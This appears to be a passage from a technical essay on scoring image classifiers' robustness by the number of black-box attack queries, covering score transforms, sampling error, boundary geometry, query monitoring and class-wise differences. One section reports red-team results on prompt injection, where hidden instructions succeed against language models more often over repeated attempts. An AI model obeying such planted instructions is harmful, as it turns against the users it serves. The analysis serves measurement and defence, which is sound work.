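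Meyers and colleagues also divide the training time per example by the expected attack time, and call a model broken if the result is above 1, since attacking it then takes less time than training it. Later work in Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), which includes this study, extends the measure from time to money. Query counts convert to money easily if the service charges by the query. At a tenth of a cent per query, a success against A costs the persistent attacker $1.61, and a success against B costs $90.10.

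### Fitting the score between 0 and 1

Canim and colleagues suggested passing the average count $N$ through a sigmoid but did not give its constants. With a midpoint of 1,000 queries and a scale of 200, the score is $1/(1 + e^{-(N - 1000)/200})$. The table compares this score with two logarithmic scores.

| Average count $N$ | Sigmoid of $N$ | $\log_{10} N$ | $N/(N + 1{,}000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
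| 500 | 0.08 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 0.993 | 3.30 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 1.000 | 4.30 | 0.95 |

The sigmoid rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between counts of 561 and 1,439. To three decimal places, every count above about 2,520 scores 1.000. A better starting point cut the average for Sign Flip Attack on ResNet-50 from 10,522 queries to 2,350, but this score would have fallen only from 1.000 to 0.999. A larger scale would move the problem to other counts, because query counts for attacks on the same classifier can differ a thousandfold, and a sigmoid of the raw count can't show differences at both ends of such a range.

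A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal differences, so going from 200 queries to 2,000 adds as much to the score as going from 2,000 to 20,000. That suits counts whose orders of magnitude are more reliable than their digits. A supplier who insists on a score between 0 and 1 can use $N/(N + 1{,}000)$, shown in the last column. This is the sigmoid of the natural logarithm of the count, with a midpoint at $\ln 1{,}000$ and a scale of 1. It also flattens, but at much higher counts.

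The score also depends on whether the supplier averages or takes logarithms first. Averaging the logarithms of individual runs and converting back gives the geometric mean, which a few very long runs affect much less. With censored runs counted as 10,000, the geometric mean is 675 for A and 6,310 for B, compared with restricted means of 1,450 and 9,010. All of these transformed scores still depend on the budget. A client can always compute them from the raw average or the curve, so there is little reason to publish only the transformed figure.

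### How much the average moves

An average over a sample of inputs would change with a different sample. But when Zheng and colleagues tested attacks on their five random sets of ImageNet pictures, the success rates, average query counts and ranking of the attacks barely changed between sets. They also compared five random pictures within each class and found that results for the same attack varied widely. How hard a picture is to attack depends largely on where it lies relative to the classifier's boundaries.

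These two results fit together, because differences between single pictures largely cancel in a large average. Zheng and colleagues give a limit for how much can remain. If every result lies between 0 and $M$ and the average covers $C$ pictures, its standard deviation is at most

$$\frac{M}{2\sqrt{C}}.$$

With a budget of 10,000 queries per picture, the standard error of the mean query count is at most 158 queries for 1,000 pictures and 500 queries for 100 pictures. The standard error of a success rate is at most 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 pictures and 5 percentage points for 100.

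For classifier A, the actual standard deviation of the restricted mean is about 285 queries with 100 inputs. If the supplier and a client each draw their own 100 inputs, the gap between their averages has a standard deviation of about 400. A client who measures 2,000 against a published 1,450 therefore has no good reason to accuse the supplier of misreporting. Cutting the standard deviation of a single score to a tenth would take a hundred times as many runs, or 10,000 runs and about 14.5 million queries. The five ImageNet sets had one picture per class, so their stability is not evidence about the score for any particular class. Measuring that score requires a separate sample from the class.

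### Fixing the number of queries

Testers can also design the test so that no runs are censored. *RoBIC* gives the adversary 5,000 queries for each picture and measures how much the adversary had to alter the picture to cause an error. A label-based attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, so there is an alteration to measure whenever the tester stops the attack.

The benchmark measures an alteration by its distortion, $D$, the root mean square change to the brightness values on the scale of 0 to 255. Changing every value by 3 gives a distortion of 3. It then plots the accuracy $\eta(D)$ that remains when the adversary may use distortions up to $D$. On the networks tested, the plots closely followed an exponential decline,

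$$\eta(D) = \eta(0)\,e^{-\lambda D},$$

with an average fit ($R^2$) of 99%. The score is the half-distortion, $D_{1/2} = \ln 2/\lambda$, at which accuracy has fallen to half its starting value. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Because the score is relative to the accuracy $\eta(0)$ on unaltered pictures, pictures that were wrong from the start don't affect it, and the benchmark reports accuracy separately.

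One published version of ResNet-50 labels 77.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly and has a half-distortion of 2.77. According to the formula, its accuracy should be about 39% at a distortion of 2.77 and about 19% at 5.54. Another version, trained differently, has a half-distortion of 4.35 and labels 80.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly. An adversarially trained version has a half-distortion of 9.88 but labels only 60.8% correctly, so a supplier who published only its half-distortion would omit its lower accuracy on unaltered photographs.

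*RoBIC* describes its score as parameter-free. The tester doesn't have to choose a perturbation limit, but still has to choose the attack and the number of queries. Choosing 5,000 queries was sensible because SurFree had stopped improving on an EfficientNet by 3,000, though it might need more than 5,000 on another network. The black-box test also requires a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, which rules out defences that add noise to the input.

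The noise-to-class count has no original picture, so there is no distortion to measure. The nearest equivalent would be to fix the number of queries and report the highest probability each run reached. Nguyen and colleagues did roughly this in 2014, reporting the median confidence after a set number of generations. Every run contributes a figure, and a median of probabilities is easy to understand. However, the temperature directly affects that median, so the supplier would have to calibrate the classifier first.

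### Success after several attempts

Some developers of language models now publish points on a curve of this kind from tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. An attempt in these tests isn't necessarily a query in the sense used for classifiers, because the system may reply many times within one attempt and the attacker need not be a fixed search program. But the success rate after $k$ attempts is still one minus the survival curve at $k$.

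An early example is the security firm Gray Swan's test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 also breaks the results down by setting. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, VentureBeat reports, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

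By July 2026, the published figures also covered competing models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports attack success rates, within 15 attempts, of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5, again in a Gray Swan test. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

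Several points on the curve let us check whether the hazard is constant. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the success rate after $k$ attempts would be $1 - (1-p)^k$.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Reported rate | Rate with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
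| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

In every row the reported rate is lower, and much lower after a hundred attempts or more. The most likely explanation is that the test scenarios differ in difficulty, so attacks succeed early on the easy ones and the remaining ones are harder. If a developer publishes only the single-attempt rate, readers therefore can't work out the rates for more attempts. VentureBeat compared safety documents from around May 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, and Google and Meta published no such breakdown.

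The number of attempts and the scenarios vary between tests, so 2.0% within 15 attempts in one test can't be compared with 63% within 100 in another. A few points also leave much of the curve undetermined. For Opus 4.5, they only narrow the restricted mean with a budget of 100 attempts to between 41 and 69.

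## What a high or low count says about the classifier

Once a supplier has fixed the adversary, the threshold, the reply format and the way of averaging, any difference between two classifiers' query counts comes from the classifiers, apart from sampling error. The count depends on the starting input's distance from the decision boundary, the shape of that boundary, and the number of input dimensions, which for a picture is the number of brightness values. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of inputs where the label changes. Nearly all the evidence comes from runs that start from a photograph and end at the first error.

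### Distance, dimension and shape

Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance $r$ from the photograph, and that the true class's score falls steadily on the way there. A white-box adversary that takes steps of length $s$ along the true gradient arrives after $r/s$ steps. NES can take steps of the same length, but it uses $2m$ queries to estimate each direction, and only a fraction of each step leads towards the boundary. That fraction is the cosine $\sqrt{m/(m+d+1)}$ from the earlier formula, so when $d$ is much larger than $m$ the count is about

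$$T \approx 2m \cdot \frac{r}{s} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{m+d+1}{m}} \approx \frac{2r}{s}\sqrt{md}.$$

With $r = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and 25 random directions, the run takes about 5,600 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 38,800 on an ImageNet image. The white-box adversary takes ten steps for both.

Doubling the distance to the error doubles the query count, as one would want from a robustness score. But the ImageNet count is seven times the CIFAR-10 count even though the error is no further away. A supplier whose service accepts larger images could therefore get a higher score without having a better classifier.

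Measured counts also tend to be higher on ImageNet. SimBA's count should grow with the square root of $d$ in much the same way, and in tests by Qin and colleagues its average without a defence was 2.7 times higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This comparison is rough because the networks differed and the averages leave out failed runs, which were much more common on ImageNet. An attack can also avoid some of the extra queries by searching over fewer numbers, as Square Attack does with its patches.

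Zheng and colleagues ranked 1,000 ImageNet photographs by the number of queries needed to attack each one on ResNet-50, to find out what makes a picture hard to attack. Every attack failed on some photographs, and others took a very large number of queries. They then used a visualisation tool to map the classes around hard, medium and easy photographs. The hard ones lay far from any boundary, while the easy ones lay close to a boundary or among small fragments of several classes.

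Fragments make an untargeted attack easier because the program can succeed by reaching any of several nearby regions. In a targeted attack, only the fragments of one class count. The shape of the error regions can also make an attack harder. Suppose the only nearby error is a narrow spike that reaches to within 1 unit of the photograph, and all other errors are at least 5 units away. The photograph is fragile by the usual definition, but a program that misses the spike still has to travel at least 5 units.

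The maps are better evidence about the broad layout of the classes than about the nearest error. Each shows a two-dimensional slice through a space of $d = 150{,}528$ dimensions. If the boundary were flat and the slice were chosen independently of the shortest path to it, a boundary 1 unit away would typically appear about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 274, units away on the map. A photograph can therefore sit in the middle of a large, solid region on the map and still have an adversarial example very close to it.

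### Random noise and nearby errors

The same geometry explains why a classifier can pass many random trials and still be easy to fool. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined two kinds of robustness for binary classifiers, both averaged over the data. Adversarial robustness is the length of the smallest change that switches the label. Robustness to random noise is the largest length at which a change in a random direction leaves the label unchanged with a chosen high probability. They proved that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise is larger than adversarial robustness by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

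Their running example is a set of square pictures, each with one line on it. In the first class the line is vertical and every pixel is slightly brighter, by an amount $a$, and in the second the line is horizontal and every pixel is darker by $a$. A linear classifier can sort these pictures perfectly by adding up the brightness, without using the direction of the line. To switch its answer, an adversary only has to change every pixel by $a$, a change of length $\sqrt{d}\,a$ for a picture with $d$ pixels.

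In pictures 100 pixels square, with $a = 0.001$, the adversary changes each pixel by 0.001, far too little to see. Random noise mostly cancels out when the classifier adds up 10,000 pixels, so the noise has to be about 0.1 per pixel, a hundred times larger, to switch even 16% of the answers. Fawzi and colleagues contrast this with a quadratic classifier that does respond to the direction of the line. In their example with four pixels, an adversary has to alter the line visibly to fool it. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

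For any flat boundary at distance $r$, the chance that a random change of length $R$ crosses it is about

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{R}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve up to the given point. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a random change 20 times longer than the shortest adversarial one succeeds about once in 360 trials. At ten times the length it succeeds about once in 70 million, and at five times less than once in $10^{28}$.

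Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, tested this on trained networks. For each picture, they used a gradient-based attack to find an adversarial change, then tried 2,000 random changes up to two, five or ten times as long and recorded whether any fooled the network. For the three sets of small pictures, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, and the table gives the median over pairs of neighbouring classes. The last three columns cover only pictures on which the gradient attack succeeded.

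| Test pictures | Values per picture | Gradient attack succeeds | Random, up to 2× | Random, up to 5× | Random, up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
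| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

A tester who attacked ResNet-50 with random changes and a budget of 2,000 queries would have recorded 97.5% of these pictures as censored runs, even though every one of them had a known adversarial example that used a change a tenth as large.

The random changes nevertheless worked much more often than a flat boundary predicts. At the predicted success rate of one in 70 million, 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the gradient attack's, should almost never have fooled a CIFAR-10 network, but they fooled one on two pictures in five. One possible reason is that the gradient attack didn't find the shortest adversarial change. If its changes were about 1.6 times as long as necessary, the formula would give roughly the observed rate on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they would have to be many times longer than necessary,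 so curved boundaries probably matter there too.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random trials work. If the typical distance from the data to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, the chance that a random trial finds an error stays above a fixed level. Random testing can therefore expose a classifier with almost no margin, but it misses the errors when there is even a small margin. Adding random noise to the training pictures left the CIFAR-10 networks about as easy to attack and made them much less accurate.

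### Why some architectures take more queries

Zheng and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks by AQN divided by ASR, using untargeted attacks limited to changes of 0.03 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 8 on the 255-point scale. For most attacks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which relates distant parts of a picture directly, and ConvNeXt-T is a newer convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. Inception-V3, an older network, did as well as or better than those two against Sign-OPT, Bandits, AdvFlow and the Parsimonious attack.

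The researchers attribute the difference to the shape of the boundaries. On their maps, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 have complex boundaries that break the space into fragments, while the other three networks have larger, more continuous regions. The explanation fits the counts, but it is based on slices through three randomly chosen photographs.

In the same benchmark, the newer designs were no safer than ResNet against an adversary with white-box access. Zheng and colleagues made adversarial examples on twelve networks from four families (ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, another transformer), again with a limit of 0.03. None of the twelve withstood attacks that used its own gradients. ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 appear in both experiments, so even the networks that took the most queries had errors within the limit.

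The two results are compatible because the white-box adversary can compute the direction from the model, while the black-box adversary has to work it out from replies. Zheng and colleagues traced the black-box attack NES and the white-box attack PGD on easy, medium and hard photographs. PGD needed relatively few iterations, while NES took many more queries on the same photographs and sometimes failed. They describe the NES paths as smooth and the PGD paths as looped near the boundary. However, they drew the paths with t-SNE, which distorts distances when it flattens high-dimensional data onto a page, so the shapes are weaker evidence than the counts.

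The distance to the nearest error may still differ between the two networks, because the white-box test only establishes whether an error exists within the limit. If the nearest error is 0.004 away for ResNet-50 and 0.008 away for ViT-B/16, a strong white-box attack succeeds against both, but the black-box program has to go twice as far against ViT-B/16. Comparing the smallest white-box change that causes an error in each network would show whether the extra queries came from greater distance or from a harder search.

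Some of the difference could also come from the attacks. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, note that Square Attack's design reflects how convolutional filters process images. The attack might therefore suit ResNet-50 better than a transformer, though ConvNeXt-T is convolutional and also had high ratios. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred noticeably within every model family but much less predictably between families, so a high count for ViT-B/16 under a surrogate-guided attack may be partly due to the tester choosing a surrogate unlike it.

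### Query counts and robust accuracy

The usual measure of a classifier's resistance to adversarial examples is robust accuracy, the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack within the perturbation limit. The survival curve is closely related to it. If a classifier gets a share $A$ of unaltered inputs right, and a share $S(B)$ of the runs on those inputs are still unsuccessful when the budget runs out, then

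$$\text{robust accuracy} \le A \times S(B),$$

because the strongest known attack is at least as good as the program that the tester used. The average query number gives no such limit, since it covers only the successful runs.

Adversarial training barely changed the average query number in the ResNet-50 tests described earlier. Eykholt and colleagues describe it as still the simplest way to achieve a measurable gain in accuracy under attack, so a score that barely changes with it misses the main thing a robustness score should measure. The formula can be applied to the benchmark's ResNet-50 trained against changes of up to 8 on the 255-point scale, which classifies 54.53% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed that figure, and if half the attack runs against it failed, the limit would be about 27%.

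| Comparison | Average query number | AQN divided by ASR | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 against ResNet-50 | mostly higher | mostly higher | succeeds against both |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training against ordinary ResNet-50 | about the same | higher | harder |
| ResNet-50 with RND against ordinary ResNet-50 | higher | higher | same underlying network |

The average query count doesn't rank these classifiers as robust accuracy would. It differs between two networks that are both vulnerable to white-box attack, and it doesn't reflect the improvement from adversarial training. Dividing the average by the attack's success rate makes that improvement visible, but the two networks still get different scores, and RND scores higher for noise that only masks the gradient. Of the query-based measures, the share of inputs that survive a large query budget comes closest to robust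 accuracy, provided that the attack is strong and the defence isn't distorting the classifier's replies.

Ordinary networks that all fail under white-box attack have robust accuracy close to zero, so a client can't use it to determine which of them would take an outsider longer to fool. If the weights are secret and no good surrogate exists, a difference between 500 and 5,000 queries may matter to the client, even though the errors are just as close to the original inputs in both networks.

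### What a query costs

For that client, the count measures the attacker's costs. The price of queries is usually the smallest part. At the tenth of a cent per query assumed earlier, the 5,600 queries in the CIFAR-10 example cost $5.60.

Two attacks that use the same number of queries can differ fiftyfold in running time, depending on whether they can send queries in parallel. At 0.2 seconds per reply, a hill climber takes about 19 minutes to make 5,600 queries because each query depends on the previous reply. NES can send the 50 queries for each estimate together, so the same number takes about 22 seconds if the service answers each batch in parallel.

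An attacker may also be able to reuse the result of a successful search. In the linear model that Sutton and colleagues analyse, a change that fools the classifier on one input is also likely to fool it on others of the same class. If a change that took 5,600 queries to find worked on 1,000 pictures, the attacker would have used 5.6 queries per picture. A score based on separate runs would overstate the number of queries such an attacker needs.

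The larger objection is that a count gives every query the same weight. Eykholt and colleagues, who include researchers at IBM, argue that work on adversarial examples has judged attacks too leniently and defences too strictly. Attack papers often assume that an attacker can make unlimited queries unobserved, and defences then have to protect an isolated model against that attacker. All 31 defences against such attacks in IBM's testing toolbox either change the model or filter its inputs. In practice, a model is a small part of a system whose security staff can see the traffic.

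One case Eykholt and colleagues discuss is a published attack on a program that flags improper access to patients' records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has full access to the detection model. They point out that such a person would first have to ask for access, an unusual request, and then send the model many spurious queries. They also measured how visible such probing is in general, and report that simple detection methods can stop existing attacks before they begin, though they acknowledge that these methods may not suit every application.

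If an attacker loses an account or is identified when a query raises an alarm, that can matter far more than the price of the query. If each query has an independent chance $q$ of raising an alarm, the attacker finishes a run of $T$ queries unnoticed with probability $(1-q)^T$. When $q$ is one in a thousand, that probability is 90% for 100 queries, 37% for 1,000 and about one in 22,000 for 10,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries therefore reduces the attacker's chance of staying unnoticed by much more than a factor of ten.

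Queries also differ in how suspicious they look. An attack of 1,000 queries, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising an alarm, goes unnoticed 37% of the time. An attack of 200 queries, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance, goes unnoticed only 13% of the time, so the attack with the lower query count is more likely to be caught. A supplier who wanted the score to reflect this risk would have to weight each query by its chance of raising an alarm, and the weights would depend on the monitoring around the classifier.

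The objection has less force when nobody monitors the queries. An attacker who has a copy of the model on a phone can query it without raising an alarm, and work on a surrogate leaves no trace at the service. The same classifier can therefore be much harder to attack through a monitored service than on the phone, even if both attacks take the same number of queries.

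## Differences between classes and between kinds of input

Canim and colleagues ask the supplier for a separate score for each class. A single average can overstate robustness. Suppose nine of a classifier's ten classes each take 2,000 queries to reach and the tenth takes 40. The average is (9 × 2,000 + 40)/10 = 1,804 queries, but an adversary who can choose the target will pick the tenth class and need only 40.

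The adversary doesn't have to know in advance which class is weak. Suppose one of ten classes takes 40 queries to reach and the other nine take 2,000 each. The adversary can run ten searches side by side, sending one query for each class in turn, and will succeed within 400 queries. Random sampling needs fewer, because every query tests all ten classes at once. If 40 and 2,000 are the average counts for random sampling, the weak class occupies 1/40 of the input space and each of the others occupies 1/2,000. The shares add up to 0.0295, so an adversary who will accept any class needs about 34 queries on average.

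Some attackers can't choose which class to target. Someone trying to unlock another person's phone has to reach that person's class, and a loan applicant has to reach "approved". The clients in these cases need the score for that class, and neither the average nor the minimum across classes can replace it. However, publishing every class's score lets attackers see which class to try first.

### Reaching a class and leaving it

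The 2019 score measures how hard it is to reach a class, but a client who wants a car to recognise stop signs cares more about how hard it is to move an input out of that class, whatever the new label. A class can be easy to reach but hard to leave. For example, if a classifier assigns a large region of the input space to "mouse", an adversary can reach that class easily, but photographs of mice may lie deep inside the region and be hard to push out. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) draws a similar distinction between source classes and target classes, and reports that balancing both during training makes robustness more even across classes.

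A complete description would include a count for every ordered pair of classes, because getting from cheetah to mouse may be harder than getting from mouse to cheetah. With $L$ classes there are $L(L-1)$ pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for a thousand. At 100 runs per pair and 2,000 queries per run, measuring every pair takes 18 million queries for ten classes and about 200 billion for a thousand. At a tenth of a cent per query, the thousand-class measurement would cost about $200 million, compared with $200,000 for one score per class.

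Testers try only some of the possible target classes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines an average case, which uses a random target, a best case, which uses the easiest target, and a worst case, which uses the hardest. These names describe the attacker's point of view, so a cautious client would want the best-case result. On ImageNet, the paper tries 100 random targets for each image instead of all 999. The easiest target has only a 10% chance of being in the sample, and the easiest one in the sample ranks about tenth overall on average. The best-case result therefore tends to overstate the classifier's robustness.

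*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) gives query counts for random target classes. Its NES attack needed a mean of 4,910 queries on CIFAR-10 and 24,780 on ImageNet, over 1,000 pictures each, although most runs needed only a small number. A thousand runs is about 11 for each ordered pair of original and target classes on CIFAR-10, but covers at most 0.1% of the pairs on ImageNet. A client can't tell from the means whether the long runs came from difficult pictures or difficult pairs.

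### Dogs, cats and the division into classes

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues used CPPNs to generate fooling images for AlexNet. Images for the 130 dog and cat classes, ImageNet numbers 157 to 286, ended with lower confidence scores than images for the other classes.

Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, and both may be true. One is that AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of other things. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class, so 130 classes have around 170,000. The network may use more of its units for these animals and overfit them less, which would make them harder to fake. The other explanation is competition in the softmax. An image with the features of a Japanese spaniel also has many features of a Blenheim spaniel, so the breeds share the probability and none gets close to 1.

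If the second explanation is right, the score depends on how finely the supplier divided the labels. Suppose a classifier has a single "dog" class, and a search finds an image that it classifies as "dog" with probability 0.98. If the supplier splits the class into ten breeds, the same image gets 0.098 for each. To bring one breed to 0.9, the search has to raise its logit above the other nine by $\ln 9 + \ln 9 \approx 4.39$, even ignoring the non-dog classes. At 0.02 per query, as in the earlier example, that takes 220 more queries. It would probably take longer, because a change that makes the image more dog-like raises all ten logits together. If the lead over the other breeds grows by only 0.002 per query, the search needs about 2,200 more. Every breed then scores far higher than "dog" did, even though the classifier is no better at rejecting static.

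A client who receives the whole vector of probabilities can undo the split by adding up the probabilities of the ten breeds and running the search on the total. The total would also help to distinguish between the two explanations. If it rises quickly towards 1, competition between breeds was holding the individual scores down, but if it also stays low, the amount of training data becomes the more likely reason.

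### Uneven robustness after adversarial training

Classifiers do much worse on cats when the attack starts from a photograph. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has equally many pictures of each class. With ordinary training, a white-box attack that could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 255-point scale fooled the network on every picture in every class. After adversarial training, the network classified 43.6% of attacked pictures correctly overall, with 65.7% for cars and 17.3% for cats. Adversarial training also raised the error on unaltered pictures, from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars.

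Xu and colleagues explain the gap with a model of two classes that follow bell curves of different widths. In an invented example with a single input value, the easy class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class centres on +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the adversary can shift any input by 1. Ordinary training picks the cutoff with the fewest errors on unaltered inputs, which is −0.34. Under attack, that cutoff gets about 25% of each class wrong. Adversarial training picks the cutoff with the fewest errors under attack, which is 0.24. This lowers the average error under attack from 25% to 23%, but the easy class's error falls to 11% while the hard class's rises to 35%. Because the boundary has moved towards the hard class, the adversary must shift inputs further to move them out of the easy class, and less far to move them into it.

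Newer training methods are designed to narrow the gap. Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, give more weight to classes with a high loss. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, penalise a summary of the confusion matrix, which records how often the network mistakes each class for each other one. Both groups measured accuracy under AutoAttack with a limit of 8. The table gives these accuracies, as percentages, before and after the special training.

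| Test pictures | Source | Average, before | Worst class, before | Average, after | Worst class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zhi and colleagues | 47.01 | 18.80 | 46.57 | 32.30 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network and extra data | Jin and colleagues | 63.34 | 35.10 | 62.74 | 39.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhi and colleagues | 22.19 | 1.00 | 22.92 | 2.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Jin and colleagues | 31.30 | 0.00 | 31.06 | 4.00 |

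In the first row, the average hardly moves while the worst class gains 13.5 points, so a client who saw only averages would think the training had achieved nothing. The gains in the last two rows are much less certain. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class, so going from 1% to 2% means classifying one more picture correctly. However, chance alone does not explain why the worst class's accuracy is so low. If every class had a true accuracy of 22%, the lowest measured accuracy among the 100 classes would be about 12%, not 1%.

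Jin and colleagues also found that the weakest class on the training pictures may not be the weakest on the test pictures. A supplier therefore can't rely on the training data to decide which class to test most carefully.

In 2014 dogs and cats were the hardest classes to reach with high confidence, and here photographs of cats are among the easiest to misclassify. Similarity between classes could explain both results. Zhi and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network under attack most often confuses cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs with one another. When a class resembles others, its images are close to a boundary, so a small change is enough to get them misclassified. But the similar classes also take a share of the probability, which makes a high-confidence answer hard to get. If so, the 2019 score could rank cats as the most robust class even when photographs of cats are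 the easiest to misclassify. The results come from different networks and sets of classes, so confirming this would require testing both counts on one classifier.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) compared classes across 22 adversarially trained models without running any attack. For each picture, they calculated a lower bound on the size of the alteration needed to change the label, based on how far the true class's probability exceeded the next highest. They then averaged these bounds within each class. "Cat" had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four. Two of the five ImageNet models scored 0.000 on their worst class. A picture scores zero whenever the classifier already gets it wrong, so those two scores may reflect poor accuracy on unaltered pictures as much as weak resistance to attack.

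In Shah and colleagues' results, the gap between the best and worst class grows with the average score, so they conclude that more robust models tend to treat classes less equally. Relative to the average, however, the CIFAR-10 model with the smallest gap is less equal than the one with the largest. The first has a gap of 0.111 and an average of 0.105, while the second has a gap of 0.435 and an average of 0.488. Shah and colleagues' version of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that takes the average into account, is 0.194 for the first model and 0.142 for the second. The first model's worst class also scores 0.047, against 0.218 for the second, so an adversary who can choose which class to attack would prefer the first model.

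### How many runs a class score needs

The usual test sets are too small to measure query counts for separate classes. The ImageNet sample that Zheng and colleagues used has only one photograph per class, which is too few because pictures within a class vary so much.

Shah and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to work out how precise their class scores are. It applies equally well to query counts capped at a budget $B$. With $n$ independent runs for each of $L$ classes, there is a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ that every class's measured restricted mean lies within

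$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2L/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For a budget of 10,000 queries and a probability of 95%, this gives:

| Test | Classes | Runs per class | Largest error in any class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ImageNet photograph per class | 1,000 | 1 | more than the whole budget |
| ImageNet's standard 50,000 test photographs | 1,000 | 50 | about 3,260 queries |
| CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures | 10 | 1,000 | about 550 queries |
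| Sample needed for an error of 500 | 10 | about 1,200 | 500 queries |
| Sample needed for an error of 500 | 1,000 | about 2,120 | 500 queries |

The bound allows for the most scattered results possible, so smaller samples are often enough. If the counts in each class vary as much as classifier A's did in the earlier example, with a standard deviation of 2,850, a calculation based on the normal distribution gives about 260 runs per class for ten classes and 530 per class for a thousand. At A's average of 1,450 queries per run, testing the thousand-class service would still take about 770 million queries.

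A supplier who mainly wants to find the weakest class can avoid most of this testing by first testing every class on a small sample, then testing the few with the lowest estimates thoroughly. The second round needs new runs, because the lowest of a thousand rough estimates is probably low partly by chance.

Runs that start from noise have the advantage of not needing photographs. The program can generate as many starting images as the tester wants, so only the number of queries the tester can make limits the sample size. To measure how many queries it takes to leave a class, the tester has to collect and label enough pictures of every class.

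### Text, tables and other inputs

Canim and colleagues also have other types of input in mind, including DNA sequences, text and identity graphs (networks of linked records about people). The count can be defined the same way for these, since a run still ends when $f_i(x_t)$ reaches $\tau$. But the uniformly drawn image, the perturbation limit and the small change of brightness all need replacements, and each replacement affects the count.

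| | Image | Text | Row of a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | random brightness values | random words, at a length the tester chooses | random entries, within ranges the tester chooses |
| Perturbation limit | largest change to any value, or total size of the changes | number of words changed, or a measure of meaning | a weighted cost for each column |
| Smallest step | one level of brightness | one character or word | depends on the column |

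Text has no natural equivalent of an image of random static. An image sent to a classifier has a fixed number of values, but a text can have any length, and no uniform distribution exists over texts of every possible length, so the tester has to fix a length first. The tester must also choose between drawing random characters, which gives gibberish, and drawing random words, which gives a jumble of real words. A classifier may respond to these quite differently.

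Changes to text are also coarser than changes to pictures. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word review has 20 × 29,999 = 599,980 neighbours that differ by one word, and the program can't move part of the way towards any of them. It therefore can't estimate a gradient on the words themselves by nudging each value, as ZOO does with pictures. It can shorten the search by deleting each word in turn to see which ones matter, which takes 20 queries, and then trying a list of synonyms for those. If it tries 50 synonyms for each of five words, the run takes at most 271 queries, including one for the original review. The count depends on the list of synonyms, so the supplier would have to publish that too.

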